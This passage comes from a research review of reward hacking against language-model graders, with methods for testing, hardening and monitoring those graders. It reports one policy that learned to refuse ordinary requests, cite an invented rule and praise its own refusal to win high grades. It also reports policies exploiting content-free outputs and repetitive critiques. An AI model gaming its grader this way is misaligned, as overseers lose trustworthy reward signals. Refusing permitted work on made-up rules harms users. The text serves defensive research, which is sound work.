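The reasoning graders seemed to do much better. One with 4 billion parameters had slightly lower agreement (0.86), but policies trained with it also earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Their scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

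The team read the outputs of one of these policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them and then praise its own refusal. GPT-OSS-120B gave these outputs high scores, even after the team added warnings to its prompt. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training, chose the policy's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. The policies built on Qwen models didn't do as well on that test.

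A reference should make this trick less effective, since a refusal has little in common with an expert's explanation. But the study shows that a policy can find errors that its grader shares with much stronger models, so agreement from a second grader is weak evidence that the policy has improved. It also shows that a run of 300 steps, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, can end long before a policy finds the most effective exploit.

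### Why vagueness would probably come first

Nobody seems to have measured exposure for explanations, so applying these results to them is an inference. The most likely early problem is explanations that sound plausible but are vague or incomplete, because a policy that can only partly answer a question will write many of these and almost no lone brackets.

Suppose that 20% of a policy's explanations are vague and that the grader accepts 15% of those, close to GPT-4o's false positive rate on the joke explanations. With 256 outputs per step, the exposure is 256 × 0.20 × 0.15 = 7.7 vague explanations accepted per step. That is more than 200 times the combined exposure of the 14 content-free patterns in Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policy, even if the grader accepted every one of them.

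Whether training then reinforces vagueness depends on how often the policy writes a matching explanation. Suppose the grader also accepts 90% of matching explanations and 2% of the other non-matching ones. On a question where 5% of explanations match, it accepts 9% of all outputs. Vague explanations are accepted 15% of the time, which is above that average, so they become more common. If 30% match, the grader accepts 31% of all outputs, and training makes vague explanations rarer. The risk of reinforcing vagueness is therefore greatest on hard questions, as it was for content-free outputs.

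Vague sentences may also spread early because they often appear in good explanations. A sound explanation of Oslo's winter might begin with a general sentence about seasons at northern latitudes. If training reinforces that sentence along with the mechanism that follows it, the policy will write sentences like it more often, including when it has no mechanism to add.

Graders have trouble rejecting this kind of text. All three causes of wrong credit that Mahmoud and colleagues identified could apply to the Oslo reference. A candidate could give only part of the reason, mentioning the low sun but not the spreading of its light. It could say that winter light is "weaker" and leave the grader to fill in why. Or, like the empty text, it could refer to seasonal factors and match only the topic. Splitting the reference into atomic reasons would expose some of these gaps, but the rubrics were already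 split into separate criteria, and the graders still made these errors on individual ones.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied a different kind of reward and also suggests that partial success comes first. It rewarded solutions using an imperfect check and compared that check with a stricter one. Solutions that passed the imperfect check but only partly satisfied the stricter one became more common before the policy began exploiting the imperfect check outright.

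The results with GPT-OSS-120B are the best reason to expect less trouble from a strong grader. The answers it wrongly credited stayed a fairly steady share of the newly credited ones and didn't come to dominate the run. For explanations, this might mean a modest but lasting number of vague answers. These would be harder to notice than a collapse into brackets, which anyone would spot after reading a few outputs. A vague explanation has a normal length and the right vocabulary, so a developer would have to compare it with the reference to see what is missing.

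## How can a grader be tested and improved before it sets rewards?

A developer can find many of these errors before training by testing the grader on outputs from the policy it will grade. The test has to use the same prompt and settings as the training run. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B agreed with the human labels 62.4% of the time on the hard set of VerifyBench, while Zhao and colleagues found 78.3%. A rule-based checker scored 76.0% in both studies, so the items were probably the same and the difference came from how each team ran the model.

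### Seven tests, in order

The sizes and stopping points below are mostly rules of thumb. Only the exposure threshold comes from an experiment.

| Test | What it detects | Size | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| People label the policy's outputs | Errors on ordinary candidates | 2,000 outputs, about 400 of them labelled | Fewer than about 80% of accepted explanations match |
| Hide the reference, then pair each candidate with a right and a wrong one | Verdicts that don't depend on the reference | 200 candidates | Fewer than about 80% get the right verdict both times |
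| Plant an error in the reference | Reliance on the grader's own knowledge | 200 references | Accuracy falls by more than about 10 points |
| Make small edits that change the meaning | Reversed causes, dropped conditions, wrong mechanisms | 100 of each kind | The grader accepts any kind more often than it accepts the policy's average output |
| Paraphrase matching explanations | Rejection of terse or technical wording | 200 paraphrases | Acceptance is more than about 10 points lower than for close copies |
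| Submit content-free outputs | Acceptance of symbols, stock openings and bare claims to be right | At least 300 questions per pattern | Acceptance above 1%, unless the policy almost never writes the pattern |
| Estimate exposure | The errors that training is likely to reward first | 4,000 outputs from the starting policy | About two or more wrong rewards per step for one kind of output |

Testing starts with human labels because they show how often the policy writes a matching explanation, which affects how much the grader's errors matter. If the policy is weak, labelling outputs at random wastes most of the effort. Suppose 5% of its explanations match, and the grader accepts 90% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 2,000 outputs, it accepts about 185, of which only 90 match. By labelling all 185, people can estimate the share of rewards that are deserved to within about 7 percentage points,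 whereas a random sample of 185 outputs would contain only about nine matches. Labelling 200 of the rejected outputs as well shows whether the grader is missing many matches.

Two people should label each output without seeing the grader's verdict, and the outputs should come from many questions. If errors on the same question have a correlation of 0.53, as in the case *Checking the Checkers* cites, 300 outputs from 30 questions provide about as much information as 52 independent ones.

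Hiding the reference from the grader can only reveal cues in the labelled set, so the developer has to run the paired test afterwards. Before planting errors in references, the developer has to decide whether a candidate explanation that repeats a planted error should pass.

The grader's acceptance rate for the small edits should not exceed its average acceptance rate, because GRPO reinforces only outputs that score above their group's average. If the grader accepts 10 of 100 reversals, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 6% to 17%, so a result near the limit should be checked with more examples.

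The content-free test needs no human labels, because the grader should reject every output. Lyu and colleagues needed 6,594 verdicts per grader to test 14 patterns, and all their grader tests took about 12 hours on one GPU. Developers can also search for new patterns automatically. Zhao and colleagues looked for phrases whose embeddings were close to those of phrases that had already fooled graders. One phrase they found, "mental process", fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of school arithmetic questions.

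Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tests checkers with fuzzing, a method from software testing. A program generates many wrong outputs and runs each one through the checker and a stricter version of it. It keeps those that only the stricter version rejects, then alters them to produce more. In 94 of 100 trials on a mathematics checker with deliberately planted bugs, a search of ready-made wrong outputs needed at most two tries to find one that the checker accepted. The checkers were ordinary programs, so this rate doesn't apply to language models. But a developer could use the same method by running the intended grader alongside a slower, stricter one and having people read the cases where the two disagree.

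In Ray's results, a standard checker for structured tool calls accepted none of 80 bad examples, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Developers should therefore count unreadable inputs and verdicts separately from real rejections, so that a grader doesn't seem strict just because it can't read its inputs.

### How many trials are enough?

If a grader rejects all n non-matching candidates in a test, the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate f comes from:

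(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

Lyu and colleagues' runs had 300 steps with 256 outputs each, or 76,800 outputs in total. If almost none of them matched, the bounds would allow this many undeserved rewards:

| Non-matching candidates tested, none accepted | Upper bound on FPR | Undeserved rewards in 76,800 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 2,266 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 763 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 230 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 77 |

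A perfect result on 300 candidates therefore doesn't rule out the 234 to 804 rewards that preceded exploitation in those runs. The comparison is pessimistic in one respect, because the 763 rewards could be spread over many kinds of error, while each of the team's counts covers only one pattern.

An FPR of 0.1% would give 77 undeserved rewards, which looks safe for a run of this length but not for a much longer one. Wang, Wang and colleagues' published settings call for eight critiques for each of 256 response pairs at every step, for 1,200 steps. That is about 2.5 million critiques, so the same FPR could produce nearly 2,500 undeserved rewards.

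A test on ordinary outputs can also miss a dangerous pattern by chance. A pattern at the exposure threshold of 1.92 wrong rewards per step accounts for 0.75% of 256 outputs, so a random sample of 300 would contain no wrongly accepted example of it about 10% of the time.

Sampling the policy is an easier way to rule patterns out. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 outputs, its propensity is below 0.075% with 95% confidence. Even if the grader always accepted it, its exposure would be at most 0.19, a tenth of the lowest level that led to exploitation. That sample is about 5% of the outputs the run generates. For explanations, someone would also have to sort the outputs into kinds, such as vague or reversed. A language model could do most of the sorting, but people should check a sample.

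Because propensities can change during training, developers should repeat at least the human labels and the exposure estimate on later checkpoints.

### Training a more robust grader

Zhao and colleagues tried to fix the problem of content-free outputs by adding examples of them to a grader's training data. They started with 160,000 answers that a larger model had graded. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it as wrong. These sentences usually restate the task without solving it. They excluded the phrases they planned to test from the training data.

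| Grader, 7 billion parameters | Content-free outputs accepted | Worst case | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on the 160,000 answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Trained on those and the 20,000 openings | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training on graded answers. The added openings removed most of the remaining errors and barely reduced agreement with people. A 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% in the worst case. Both new graders' worst cases were on open-domain questions, the closest of the five sets to explanations.

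The recipe doesn't transfer directly to explanations. The team could automatically label the first sentence of a mathematics solution as wrong because it rarely contains the answer, but the first sentence of an explanation may contain the whole reason, so people would have to check the shortened texts. The training data should also include complete explanations that are vague or reverse cause and effect.

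Extra reasoning during grading is not a reliable substitute. When Zhao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step and took the majority of five verdicts, the share of content-free outputs it accepted rose from 12.6% to 40.4%.

Small models trained only to give a verdict have done better. For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected answers from 19 models to questions from 24 datasets. GPT-4o labelled each answer twice, and people relabelled the harder mathematics answers and any answer whose two labels differed. The team also rewrote answers in equivalent forms so that the graders would learn to accept different notation. The resulting graders, which have 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and reply only "Correct" or "Incorrect", all scored above 95% on the team's own tests.

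The smallest xVerify model accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy didn't exploit it in any of six runs. Huang and colleagues also trained a policy with a verifier of this type and saw no reward hacking. But a verifier that resists hacking can still grade inaccurately. The smallest xVerify model was 98.5% accurate on the whole-number answers of Lyu and colleagues' policy, but only 82.5% on VerifyBench's more varied answers. Nobody seems to have tested such a model on explanations.

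A verdict-only design doesn't guarantee robustness either. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that reads the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Its accuracy on VerifyBench's mathematics questions was 89.4%, compared with 84.4% for the best xVerify model they tested, but a policy trained against it still learned to exploit it. One possible reason is that a continuous score rewards small steps towards an exploit, while a yes-or-no verdict rewards only a complete exploit.

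### More references and blocking rules

Keeping several references for a question reduces wrong rejections, but each one gives a bad explanation another chance to pass. If a grader compares a candidate with k references separately and accepts it if any comparison succeeds, and if its errors are independent, the overall false positive rate is:

1 − (1 − FPR)ᵏ

If a grader has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% on each reference and its errors are independent, accepting an explanation that matches any of four references raises the FPR to 3.9%. The real increase would probably be smaller, since a vague explanation that is wrongly accepted against one reference will often be wrongly accepted against the others too. Developers should measure the FPR with the full set of references before training. No training experiment seems to have tested whether the gain in true acceptances is worth the extra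 false ones.

Rules are precise and take little effort for patterns that a program can recognise. Lyu and colleagues wrote detectors for their 14 patterns that recognised all 6,123 known examples and flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions. A rule that blocks vague explanations without blocking short, sound ones would be much harder to write.

The policy can also switch to another pattern after one is blocked. In the team's main runs on hard questions, ten patterns exceeded the exposure threshold without taking over, and in nine of these cases a pattern with higher exposure took over in the same run. Blocking the pattern that took over delayed exploitation only slightly. In the two runs where the team instead blocked the pattern with the highest false positive rate, the policy exploited the same pattern as before. A developer should therefore block patterns starting with the highest exposure,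 until every remaining pattern is below the threshold.

Ray warns that stricter checkers may reject valid formats, so each new rule needs a test for wrong rejections. In one of Ray's tests, a widely used mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. A stricter checker accepted none of the wrong answers and still accepted all 40 correct ones.

### Updating the reward model during training

Even a robust grader may become less accurate as the policy's writing changes. One response is to keep training the grader during the run, and Wang, Wang and colleagues provide the closest evidence for explanations. Their model MetaRM predicted rewards for the training pairs that had no human critique, about four-fifths of the total. It reads only the prompt, the two responses and the policy's critique.

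The team first trained MetaRM on critiques from the starting policy. At each step of reinforcement learning:

1. The policy wrote new critiques for both kinds of data.
2. GPT-5 mini graded those that had a human critique to compare with.
3. MetaRM trained on these fresh grades.
4. The updated MetaRM scored the remaining critiques.
5. The policy trained on both sets of rewards.

MetaRM therefore learned from the policy's current writing before scoring more. The team tested it during training by comparing its scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The updated MetaRM stayed accurate, while a fixed copy started out about as accurate but gradually got worse.

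The effect on the finished critics was smaller. The next table gives average accuracy over seven benchmarks, from separate runs that seem to have lasted only about 150 steps:

| Reward where there was no human critique | Qwen critic, 7B | Llama critic, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Verdict and fixed MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Verdict and updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| Verdict and MetaRM updated faster | 54.1% | Not reported |

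Updating MetaRM added less than a point for either critic, though the benefit might grow in longer runs as a fixed model deteriorates. Doubling the learning rate and training on each batch twice gave worse results than leaving MetaRM fixed.

With grading and generation running at the same time, the whole method, including GPT-5 mini's grading, lengthened each training step by 26% for the 7-billion-parameter critic and 17% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Running them one after the other raised those figures to 85% and 33%.

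A more basic limit is that MetaRM learns from GPT-5 mini's grades, so updating it keeps its grades close to GPT-5 mini's rather than to people's. If GPT-5 mini wrongly accepts a vague critique, each update trains MetaRM to do the same. This may partly explain why repetitive critiques could still earn high rewards late in training, until the team changed GPT-5 mini's prompt.

Hong and colleagues' method, also called Cooper, gets its training signal from a more reliable source. For each question, it picks one of the policy's responses that a rule-based checker marks as correct. A language model then rewrites this response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new answer is wrong. The classifier trains on the pair by minimising:

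loss = −log σ(score of correct response − score of wrong response)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the correct response's lead grows. If the method can't make a valid pair for a question, it skips the update.

With a fixed classifier, the policy's reward jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, and its accuracy on MATH-500 collapsed. With an updated one, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. These are the averages over five mathematics benchmarks, recalculated from the paper's individual scores:

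| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed classifier | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Updated classifier | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper gives 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed classifier, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%. Updating the classifier clearly prevented the collapse, but the result was only half a point better than using the rule-based checker alone.

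The updated classifier's accuracy on VerifyBench stayed near 89.7% throughout training, so the updates did no harm. But accuracy doesn't explain why they helped, because the fixed classifier scored 89.4% and the policy still exploited it. Hong and colleagues argue that updating closes exploits as the policy finds them, but the wrong responses used for the updates are altered versions of correct solutions, not the policy's exploits. The updates may change where the classifier is weak before the policy can learn to exploit it, or they may teach the classifier to look more closely at the answer.

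Cooper depends on a rule-based checker that is almost always right when it accepts an answer. On VerifyBench's mathematics questions, 345 of the 360 answers it accepted were correct (96%), although it missed more than a third of the correct answers. No such rule exists for explanations. The nearest substitute is to have people confirm that some of the policy's new explanations match the reference, then have a model plant an error in each confirmed one. Using a second grader's verdicts instead would take less work but would pass on that grader's mistakes, as with MetaRM.

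### Checks that stay out of the reward

A developer with two graders can use one to set rewards and the other to check for non-matching explanations that the first wrongly accepts, since the policy gets no direct feedback from the second. Rewarding only explanations that both accept can reduce errors. If one grader wrongly accepts 5% of non-matching explanations and the other 10%, and their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5%. But training would then favour explanations that both wrongly accept, and the developer would have no independent way to notice.

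Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a monitor and compared its verdicts with human ones on 1,000 short mathematics answers. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.93. A grader for explanations needs a similar check before it can serve as a monitor.

The second grader should differ from the first in its developer, its prompt and preferably its method. If the first gives one verdict for the whole explanation, the second could compare each individual reason with those in the reference. A grader from the same model family may accept most of the outputs that the first wrongly accepted. Even an unrelated grader can share the first one's errors. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 also rated their policy's refusals highly.

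This kind of monitoring takes little computation. Lyu and colleagues tested 200 outputs every 10 steps. At that rate, a 300-step run needs about 6,000 extra verdicts, 8% of the number used for rewards. By comparison, Huang and colleagues' training took 25.7% longer when a language model rechecked every answer that a rule had rejected. If the reward rises while the held-out grader's scores fall, the developer should pause training and have people read the outputs on which the graders disagree. Choosing the final checkpoint by the held-out grader's score also favours checkpoints that benefit from that grader's errors, though much less than training on its scores would.

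Finding the errors that both graders share requires human checks, which take far more work. Suppose two people each label 100 accepted explanations every 50 steps, at three minutes per explanation. Over 300 steps, that takes 60 hours of work. Checks of this size would probably reveal a drop from 80% to 65% in the share of rewards that are deserved. Reliably detecting a drop to 75% would require about 1,100 explanations per check, so combining several checks makes slow declines easier to see.

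If people find a new kind of error, the developer can retrain the grader on their labels. Those labels can't then show whether the retraining worked, because the grader was trained on them. Checking that requires new explanations from the current policy, with labels that weren't used in training.
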